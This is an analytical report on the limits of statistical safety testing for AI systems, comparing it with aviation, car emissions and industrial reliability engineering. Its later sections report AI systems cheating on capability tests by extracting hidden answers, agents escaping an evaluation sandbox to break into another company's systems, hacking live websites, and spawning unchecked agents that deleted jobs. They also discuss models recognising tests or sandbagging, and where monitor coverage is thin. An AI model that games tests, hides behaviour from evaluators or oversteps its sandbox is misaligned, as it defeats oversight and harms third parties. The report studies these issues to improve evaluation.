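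An observer can start with good reasons for confidence, such as a careful design process, but the final confidence then depends mostly on those reasons rather than on the tests. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers test a system for 1,000 hours and want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. They essentially have to believe this before they start testing. A good record on earlier products helps only modestly. If a method has produced five safe products out of five, a similar calculation gives a six-in-seven chance that the next one will be safe, assuming the products are comparable.

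Finding and repairing faults also becomes less efficient as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Testing had exposed the common faults early, and the remaining ones were rare. A repair may also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long period without failures before they can trust the repaired system. An AI developer that retrains a model to block a jailbreak has the same difficulty, because retraining may change answers to unrelated prompts.

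*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the rule of three to driverless cars. Human drivers in the US cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no more dangerous, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. As with Kaur's benchmarks, the test takes far too long to be practical unless the harm is common.

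Unlike Butler and Finelli's engineers, AI developers don't have to wait for flights to take place. They can run many copies of a model at once, so three million test answers may be affordable. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had already made much longer software tests feasible. The remaining doubt was whether the test equipment, and the program that decides which answers are correct, could be trusted. For a chatbot, that program is the judge, and its false alarms would be a serious problem in a test of three million answers.

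Littlewood and Strigini also complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They had proposed none, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. By their argument, developers can still try to measure AI failure rates, but they need to state which rate their budget can support.

### Forecasting from near misses

Aircraft engineers can approve a new part without a billion hours of test data because they can test it under heavier loads than it will meet in service, or measure how fast a crack is growing, and use the result to predict behaviour they have not observed. Littlewood and Strigini thought software usually lacked the continuity needed for such predictions, because a program that handles one input correctly may fail completely on the next. A language model is closer to the aircraft part in this respect,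 because testers can estimate the probability that a given prompt will produce a harmful answer, even if it has never produced one in their test.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to predict failures among many more prompts than they had tested. Kaur's limit applies to tests that record only pass or fail, and this method avoids it by recording how close each prompt came to failing.

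The researchers first estimate the probability that each prompt will produce the harmful behaviour. Using only the ten highest probabilities, they fit a line that relates how extreme a prompt is to how rare such prompts are, then extend it to larger numbers of prompts. The method is based on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample tend to grow as the sample grows. Here the theory predicts that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts will multiply the logarithm of the highest probability by the same fraction.

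Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer one time in 10⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so one time in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The method would therefore predict that the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts produces a harmful answer about one time in 60, although no prompt in the test did so more than one time in 10,000. Testers who had sampled each of their 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have reported no failures.

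Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried the method on several Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of experiments, which used 100 to 1,000 test prompts, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been large. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of the most dangerous ones, underestimated it in 72%.

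These results are good enough to help a developer decide where to look for problems, but using them to enforce a release limit would require a wide margin. If the limit is one failure in a million and the forecast is one in five million, a tenfold underestimate would mean the true rate is one in 500,000, twice the limit. A developer could require the forecast failure rate to be at most a tenth of the limit, much as aircraft manufacturers divide their test results by a scatter factor. Even then, some of the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten would let through a model that exceeds the limit.

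Most of the experiments also measured a substitute for harm. To save computing time, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers, checked them for keywords, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

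Angell and colleagues developed a more efficient way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer directly. They sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weight each answer to reflect how likely the original model was to produce it. They report that this needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so an outside laboratory would need the developer's cooperation. They also found that harmless-looking changes in a prompt's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a test with one wording per request could miss the prompts that matter most to the forecast.

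Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and that users do not adapt to the model's answers. An attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the request breaks both assumptions. The method therefore works better for accidental failures, or for a large crowd of people who each try something once, than for a determined expert.

The researchers also never forecast more than about 1,000 times beyond their test, because checking longer forecasts would have cost too much. They still expect the method to work for deployments of billions of requests, since each tenfold increase in requests extends the line only a little. Butler and Finelli had warned against such reasoning, because engineers can check a reliability model only at failure rates high enough to observe, and a model that is accurate there may be wrong about much rarer failures.

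Developers could reduce how far they have to extrapolate from tests by releasing a system in stages. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to update the forecast after release as real requests arrive. A developer might open the maths tutor to one school, forecast the risk for ten schools, and expand only if the forecast stays below its limit. The FAA's rule for aircraft still undergoing fatigue tests is similar but much stricter, since it never lets an aircraft in service make more flights than the test has simulated.

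## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

The fifth premise is that a model will behave in use as it did in the test. Finding no failures on 30,000 prompts puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts like those. The premise does not hold if users send inputs that the testers didn't, if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test, or if the developer changes the system afterwards.

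### When users and testers send different things

Suppose a fault makes the children's maths tutor give a harmful answer to every message that includes a photo. Testers mostly type their prompts, so only one in 100,000 prompts in their pool has a photo, while pupils attach photos of their homework to 40% of messages. A test of 3,000 prompts drawn from that pool would find no failures 97% of the time. The developer would then calculate an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, even though the tutor would fail on 40% of messages in use.

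Kaur generalises this argument. Whichever set of prompts testers sample from, the harm may come from inputs that they almost never sample but users send often. A test that finds no failures therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless the developer also assumes some link between testing and use.

A simple linking assumption is that no kind of input is more than w times as common in use as in the test, and that inputs of each kind are otherwise alike. Then

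failure rate in use ≤ w × failure rate in the test

If w is 5, the 3,000 clean prompts support a limit of 0.5% in use. In the photo example w is 40,000, so the formula gives no useful limit. A developer can use its records to estimate w for differences it thinks to count, such as language, length and attachments, but not for differences nobody has noticed.

Kaur also measured how closely two public test sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and the 400 prompts in HarmBench, resemble 9,089 opening messages from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages, both in their words and in their meaning, as measured by a neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together. On other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real messages,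 so combining them would not reproduce ordinary use.

This is less damaging than it may seem, because nobody writes a set of harmful requests to resemble ordinary traffic. Kaur points out that the real messages represent everyday use, not attacks, so a benchmark could differ greatly from them and still resemble what attackers send. Outsiders can't check this without a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none, and ranks building one above enlarging the benchmarks. AI companies could privately compare the benchmarks with attacks on their own products and publish the result.

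Even a well-matched test can mislead if the model has learned to refuse particular wordings of a harmful request instead of the request itself. Kaur recommends reporting the success rates of known and new families of attack side by side. A large gap between them would suggest that the model had mainly learned to resist the known attacks.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers look for evaluation awareness in two main ways. They can read a model's written reasoning and count remarks such as "I think you're testing me". They can also examine the model's internal activations for patterns associated with being tested, which may reveal awareness that the model never puts into words.

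Remarks by a model that it may be being tested used to be rare. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, recalled that Claude Sonnet 3.7 made them spontaneously in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. Fortune (2025) reported that they appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, especially when the scenarios were strange. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly higher awareness of being tested than in earlier models. Anthropic adds in its June 2026 card for the more capable Claude Mythos 5 that this awareness is "not always verbalized".

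Estimates from activations are harder to compare. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, the summary *Evaluation Awareness* gives a rate of about 29%, while TechRadar reports hidden awareness in 7.6% of interactions. The figures may measure different things, and neither is much use without a description of what the researchers counted.

It would help more to know how often a model suspects a test during real use. *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (RoboRhythms, 2026) reports that Anthropic developed a tool that translates activations into readable text, and found unspoken suspicion of a test in 26% of problems from a coding benchmark but under 1% of real sessions. RoboRhythms is a blog and gives these figures second-hand, but if they are right, the model can distinguish some tests from real use.

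In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Whether recognition changes the result

A model that recognises a test may behave as it would have anyway, behave better than usual, or "sandbag", meaning perform below its real ability. Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that a model could do this to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

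Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests, never misbehaves in those, and never suspects a test in real use. Then

misbehaviour rate in use = measured rate ÷ (1 − a)

If *a* is 29%, the true rate is about 1.4 times the measured one, which a modest safety margin would cover. If *a* is 90%, the true rate is ten times the measured one. But the formula assumes that the tests the model recognises are otherwise like the rest. It fails if the model recognises exactly the scenarios that offer the best opportunity to do harm.

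In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects to Anthropic's view that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines the company's assessments. Thezvi argues that a dangerous model would have more reason than a harmless one to behave well under test, so this awareness undermines the assessments most when the model is dangerous.

Kaur shows why running more tests would not solve this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model would recognise the whole set of tests and pass all of it. If a developer starts with a 50% probability that the model is unsafe, passing the tests can never lower that probability below about 9%, however many tests the developer adds. If the chance of recognition is 50%, the limit is about 33%.

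Researchers can study the effect of a model's awareness that it is being tested by suppressing the activations linked to that awareness and running the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, but its other behaviour changed little, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness* describes a similar result for Mythos Preview, whose rates of bad behaviour stayed below those of two older models even with its awareness suppressed.

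Anthropic has two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than its tests suggest. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would protect it in use. The blogger thezvi thinks it should be fairly easy to find out which is right. One way is to check whether the same activations appear when real users attempt misuse.

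Another weakness of the experiment is that the suppression reduced what the model said about being tested but, as thezvi notes, had much less effect on unspoken awareness. A small change in behaviour might therefore mean either that awareness matters little or that most of it remained.

### What more realistic tests achieve

If strange scenarios let a model recognise a test, testers can try to make them less strange. Kumari reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure.

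In one experiment, Anthropic tried two ways of making its tests more realistic. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, which is mildly reassuring. Several models took fewer unprompted actions, but this was not clearly an improvement. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave, which the realistic versions often placed later in the task and surrounded with routine material.

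A lower misbehaviour rate can therefore mean that the opportunity to misbehave was harder to find. Testers could account for this by recording whether the model found the opportunity, for instance by opening the file containing a password, and calculating the rate only from the runs in which it did.

Another partial remedy is to choose transcripts in which the model doesn't mention being tested. Anthropic did this for the main case studies in a separate investigation, but warned that it was far from enough to rule out the possibility that the model knew it was being tested and didn't say so.

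### The car that recognised its test

Regulators used to test a car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. Some Volkswagen cars carried software that detected this pattern and cut their pollution only in the laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that the software used signals such as the steering wheel's position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

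As with the Comet cabin, more laboratory tests would only have repeated the wrong result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They tested only three diesel cars, but the difference in the two Volkswagens was large enough to detect without a bigger sample or any knowledge of how the software worked.

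The European Union began requiring on-road tests for new types of car in 2017 and kept the laboratory test alongside them. Road tests are less repeatable because traffic, weather and drivers vary, so regulators set in advance how far road emissions could exceed the laboratory limit. Nitrogen oxide emissions could at first be up to 2.1 times that limit, and later 1.5 times, which included an allowance for error in the portable instruments.

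An AI developer could do something similar by measuring the same behaviour in tests and in use and setting a limit on the gap. Suppose the maths tutor refuses 99% of prohibited requests in testing, but reviewers who read a random sample of real sessions find that it refuses only 90%. The developer would know that the test had failed to predict behaviour in use, even before finding out why.

The comparison with cars has limits. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. Testers could vary the few signals the car relied on, but a model might use any detail of a text. On-road testing works because every car emits exhaust on every trip. A developer can't use the same method to measure the gap between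 tests and use for a harm that happens once in ten million sessions.

### Whether monitoring can make up for weak tests

Anthropic wants part of its safety argument not to depend on realistic tests. Kumari gives monitoring during deployment as the main example. In thezvi's summary, the argument is that a model could hardly cause a catastrophe without taking many incriminating steps, and that monitors would catch at least one of them.

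The strength of this argument depends on how much the monitors cover. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) lists their coverage of Anthropic's internal traffic. One monitor checks all the extended reasoning from the most common agent programs. A second, which also receives the instructions given to the model, checks 25% of the important actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other traffic in which the model may be using tools. If a monitor samples calls at random, its chance of checking at least one harmful call rises with the number of harmful calls, just as an attacker's chance of success rises with repeated attempts.

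At 25% coverage, the sample has a 94% chance of including at least one call from a harmful plan that takes ten calls. At 0.2% coverage, the chance is only 18% for a plan that takes 100 calls, and 86% for one that takes 1,000. The monitor must also detect the harm in the sampled calls. Finding no harm is therefore good evidence that there were no long campaigns in well-covered traffic, but weak evidence that there were no short ones elsewhere. ai.rud.is reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's latest change in its risk rating all happened where coverage was 0.2%.

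According to thezvi, Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three cases they hacked real websites. The company didn't notice until it reviewed old records after problems at OpenAI. Three cases in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, so a reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one.

Developers can test their monitoring, just as they test their models. A researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. This kind of work could eventually show what share of harmful actions monitors catch. Until developers know that, monitoring can support test results but can't replace them. Anthropic also warns that models may understand their monitoring better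 than researchers think. If so, the evidence from both tests and monitoring would be weaker.

### When the system changes after the test

Developers usually change a system soon after testing it, by retraining the model, changing its instructions or connecting it to new tools. If the maths tutor can only write text, the worst it can do is give a bad answer. Once it can send email, it can also forward a pupil's private messages to someone else, which none of the earlier tests covered.

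A change in settings can matter as much as a new model. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic let contractors use its models without the filters that block requests about biological weapons. The Next Web reports 133 million exchanges (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*), and ai.rud.is puts the number of contractors at roughly 50,000. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the recording of what they would have flagged, so nobody saw a warning.

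Anthropic later searched the stored transcripts with another AI model, which flagged 62 that did not come from red teaming, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse. The contractors may have done no harm, but test results for the filtered system did not apply to the system they were using. A simple check would probably have exposed the problem within a day. A developer can test every route into the system by automatically sending a harmless request that the filters should always block, and raise an alarm if the request gets an answer.

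Old settings can also cause failures when an agent is used in a new way. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Outdated instructions caused it to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Monitoring covered none of these agents, so the company discovered the problem from the missing jobs.

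Developers could decide before release which changes invalidate a test result and which call for a shorter retest. A new model or tool might require the full set of tests, while a small change in the instructions might require 300 prompts. But 300 prompts without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 1%, so a short retest can catch a broken filter but miss a small increase in a rare harm.

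### Three answers from one test

Even when the system stays the same, testers may have to decide whether what a model did in a test would count in use. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tests consist of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

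GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
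|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

All three rules are defensible. Counting a cheat as a failure shows how often the model finishes the work without cheating, but it underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success shows what the model can achieve by any means, but credits it for exploiting a bug that may exist only in the test. Leaving the attempts out avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of its longest tasks, so the range extends to more than five years of full-time work.

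METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

For a release decision, the cheating may be more informative than the time horizon. A company that asks the model to make a program pass its checks could receive a program that fools the checks. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if the next model misbehaves less, it may have improved or learned to hide the behaviour. METR thinks that ordinary tests before release can't distinguish the two, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's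 internal systems.

### When the test causes the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were supposed to be confined to an isolated environment. According to Kumari, OpenAI said that they had become focused on solving the evaluation and had tried to access its solutions.

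The incident suggests that an agent may pursue an assigned goal past the limits its developer has set, which could also happen when a customer assigns the goal. OpenAI later found earlier signs of this in a training run that contributed to the model, where the model had sometimes searched for hidden files and probed the limits of its tools. The incident is not clear evidence of evaluation awareness, because OpenAI did not explicitly conclude that the models knew they were being tested.

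Later that month, AISI tested several models on one cybersecurity challenge. According to ai.rud.is, AISI deliberately gave them internet access and removed their normal safeguards. In 10 of the 122 runs, models acted against real targets on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to ai.rud.is, the company thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic was right to give weight to the incidents, because those arguments relied partly on tests in which such behaviour had not appeared.

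These incidents make it harder to test AI agents under real conditions, as the car industry does with cars on the road. A car on a test drive pollutes the air slightly, but an agent tested on the live internet may attack a company that never agreed to take part. Testers can use a sealed copy of a network instead, and they should try to break through its isolation themselves before they put a capable model inside. But a sealed copy will always differ from the real internet in some details, which a model could use to recognise the test.

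## Combining results for layered safeguards

Even if a model behaved in use exactly as it did in testing, its score would not be enough to determine whether the finished system is safe, because filters and account bans can make the system safer than the model alone, and tools can make it more dangerous. The sixth premise is that a developer can combine results for the separate parts into a result for the whole system.

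*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) shows how adding one safeguard can change a system's behavior. The study put a filter called Jev in front of a language model. The filter blocked 517 of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests before they reached the model, which might have refused many of them anyway. But refusals of harmless prompts in another test set rose from three to 27, and the filter caused 24 of them. A developer that tested only the model would have missed this ninefold increase in needless refusals.

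A ban targets the attacker rather than the message. Suspending suspicious accounts, for example, made a pupil much less likely to get prohibited content from the children's maths tutor. Tools increase the risk, as the tutor's access to email did. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) points out that an agent can also use the wrong tool or act outside its approved scope. A test of the model's answers alone would miss both problems.

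### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the tutor has three safeguards, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Independence is a strong assumption. The developer may have built all three safeguards from the same list of prohibited topics, and if someone left self-harm off the list, all three will miss requests about it. Engineers who design automatic protection for industrial plants, a field called functional safety, often allow for such common causes with the beta-factor model. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines β as the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that this cause disables every component at once. For n safeguards that each miss a share p of attacks,

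share that gets through ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

If β is 10%, 1% of attacks get through because of the shared cause, and another 0.07% get through because all the safeguards happen to fail separately on the same attack. The total is about 1.1%, nearly eleven times the figure for independent safeguards.

| Safeguards | Gets through if independent | Gets through if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
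| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

Adding more than three safeguards hardly helps, because the share of attacks that get past all of them can never fall below βp. Reducing β, the overlap between their failures, helps much more. If the developer cut β to 1% and each safeguard still missed 10% of attacks, three safeguards together would let through only 0.2%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if their failures coincide perfectly. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique whose failures differ from those of existing ones. For example, if one filter misses 10% of attacks, adding a second that misses 5%, all of which the first also misses,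 still lets 5% through. Adding an independent filter that misses 30% instead lets only 3% through.

The value of β is hard to determine. Rausand describes a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions in IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The questions cover, for instance, how far apart the components are and whether they use different technology and maintenance staff. The answers give a β between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves.

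*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggested values of β between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, which is higher than the 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 handbook. The installations differed greatly, and some had recorded no common-cause failures for certain equipment. In the tutor example, raising β from 5% to 20% increases the share of attacks that get through from 0.6% to 2.1%. An AI developer could collect similar data by checking, each time one safeguard misses an attack in use, whether the others missed it too.

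When engineers can identify a shared cause, they can model it directly instead of including it in β. Zio (2025) gives the example of 15 redundant components, each with a 20% chance of failure. The chance that all 15 fail independently is about 3 in 100 billion. If they share a power supply that fails one time in 100,000, the supply is about 300,000 times as likely to cause a system failure as independent component failures are. The setting that switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors was a shared cause, since it also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught.

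The beta-factor model treats failures as chance events, a weakness that matters more for AI than for valves. The 1.1% therefore applies to a varied mix of attacks. An attacker who discovers the shared cause will stop using the other attacks and may then succeed nearly every time.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that versions of the same program written by different people would fail independently. In N-version programming, several such versions run side by side and vote, so the majority should overrule a version that makes a mistake. Knight and Leveson tested whether the versions do fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

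Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students, who were told not to discuss the project with one another, produced 27 programs. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

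Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests. Such a large excess is almost impossible by chance, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

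About half of the faults affected two or more programs. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not always true once a computer has rounded the numbers. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so they did not come only from bad habits learned from the same teachers. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder than others, and that different people make the same mistakes on the hard parts. Debugging might also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

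A single experiment with short programs written by students cannot establish how much overlap to expect elsewhere. Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming might still be useful if engineers allowed for shared faults. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

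*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) report that layered AI safeguards can share weaknesses too, so results for separate layers may overstate how well they protect together.

A developer can avoid guessing at the overlap by attacking the assembled system. In the tutor example, 3,000 attacks of the same mix would produce about three successes if the safeguards were independent and about 32 if β were 10%, so the two cases would be easy to distinguish. This method fails when the claimed rate is too small to test, as when a developer multiplies three miss rates of one in 1,000 to claim that only one attack in a billion gets through. Butler and Finelli made this objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments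 cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify it either.

### Four ways to merge unlike results

The beta-factor formula works for safeguards that all try to stop the same attacks. A developer usually has to combine more varied evidence, and its choice of method can decide whether the product passes. Suppose testers have these four invented results for the maths tutor:

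| Test | Score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses prohibited requests | 99% | 0.1 |
| Refuses the same requests after rewording | 97% | 0.2 |
| Answers correctly despite spelling mistakes | 96% | 0.5 |
| Monitor catches planted harmful sessions | 70% | 4 |

The likelihood ratios compare an unsafe tutor with an acceptable one, so a ratio below 1 is evidence of safety. Multiplying all four gives 0.04, which takes someone who began with even odds to a 3.8% probability that the tutor is unsafe. With limits that a company might plausibly set, the methods disagree:

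| Method | Result | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90.5% | At least 90% | Release |
| Worst score | 70% | At least 80% | Do not release |
| Likelihood ratios | 3.8% probability that it is unsafe | At most 5% | Release |
| Qualitative judgement | Every session the monitor missed contained a photo | Reviewers must agree | Release without photo uploads |

Averaging lets good results on spelling tests offset poor monitoring, which is hard to defend. It makes more sense when the results cover different portions of the same traffic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends weighting the failure rate for each kind of harm by how often that kind comes up in real use. In its example, models refused sexual and violent requests at similar rates, but users would encounter sexual content about ten times as often because they ask for it more. A weighted average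 is a reasonable estimate of how many harmful answers users will receive. It would still need to account for severity, because otherwise a rare catastrophic harm would count for less than a common minor one.

Bousetouane, who is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which makes a tool for testing agents, proposes a compromise. His ProofAgent Index multiplies four scores and takes the fourth root, so a low score pulls the result down more than it would in an ordinary average. The tutor would get 89.6% and narrowly miss the 90% limit that it passed before. A separate rule for serious defects caps the index below the level needed for release if there is a critical safety failure or required evidence is missing, however good the other scores are.

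Whether the worst component score is a cautious estimate of the whole system's safety depends on how the parts connect. If three filters each stop 90% of attacks, together they stop at least 90%, so the worst score is a safe estimate. If an agent has to complete three steps, and each independently goes safely 90% of the time, the whole task goes safely only 73% of the time, so the worst score overstates the system's safety.

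Likelihood ratios are the only one of these methods that accounts for the strength of each piece of evidence. As Kaur showed, a clean pass on AdvBench is weak evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. Adding a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, would not help much. If a model were considered equally likely to have a harm rate of 0.1% or 0.05%, and it passed every prompt in both AdvBench and the 313-prompt StrongREJECT, the probability that its rate is 0.1% would fall only from 50% to about 40%, even though its average score would be perfect.

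But developers can multiply the ratios only if each result adds new evidence. The tutor's second test reworded the requests from its first test, so multiplying both ratios may count some of the evidence twice. If the second result adds nothing, the product is 0.2, the probability that the tutor is unsafe rises to 17%, and the verdict changes to "do not release". Developers also need controls to estimate the ratios, as they do for red-team campaigns.

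Qualitative judgement is the only method here that used the photos, and it led to a sensible restriction that no formula would have produced. But it also depends most on who the reviewers are and what pressure they face. Another panel might reject the tutor altogether, and a panel with a launch date to meet might decide that pupils seldom send photos. For a decision like this one, it may be best to use the numbers to block release when a critical test fails, and to let reviewers add restrictions but not overrule the block.

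### The Composable Assurance Framework

Companies that update a product every week cannot convene a new panel for each change. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes software that would automate much of the combining.

The Composable Assurance Framework stores each test result as a "formal safety assertion" with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. In one example, an image classifier scored 0.85 against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The evidence field includes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the tested file that changes if the file changes. Evaluators can use the hash to check whether a result belongs to the current version or an older one.

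The software then combines these records by rules that the developer chooses. Zhao illustrates three:

- A weighted average merges two collections of documents. If 8,000 documents are 95% accurate and 2,000 are 80% accurate, the merged collection is 92% accurate.
- A minimum covers two models that vote. If their robustness scores are 0.8 and 0.6, the pair gets 0.6.
- A logical "and" covers properties that depend on others. The system counts as truthful only if the checks on its data and on its document search have both succeeded.

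Zhao demonstrates the framework on one chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Live monitoring finds that the rate of factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%. The software alerts the engineers because the rate is above 3%, and restores the previous version because it is also above 4%. Zhao calls the case study a proof of concept and does not claim it shows that the framework will work everywhere. The demonstration shows that software can apply a chain of rules to results and act on them. It does not test whether systems that pass cause less harm than systems that fail, and the software would respond the same way if the scores were misleading.

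None of the three rules has a term for shared causes of failure. The weighted average doesn't need one, because 92% is the share of accurate documents in the merged collection. But it may still mispredict the chatbot's error rate. For example, if half of users' questions concern the 2,000 new documents, the relevant accuracy is 87.5%.

Taking the minimum is riskier, although Zhao describes it as conservative. If the two models fail on entirely different images, both are right on only 40% of all images. They disagree on the other 60%, so the pair's accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on how the system settles disagreements. The "and" rule treats every passed check as certain. If the same faulty judge scored both checks, one error could make the whole system count as truthful, and the hashes would verify only that the judge had examined the right files.

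Zhao suggests several extensions, including confidence intervals, cautious rules for conflicting results and signed approval from human experts. These would help with uncertainty, but they would not show whether two results share a weakness. A simple addition might be a seventh field listing what each result relies on, such as the underlying model, the training data, the judge and the team that wrote the prompts. The software could then warn a developer before it multiplied two results that relied on the same judge.

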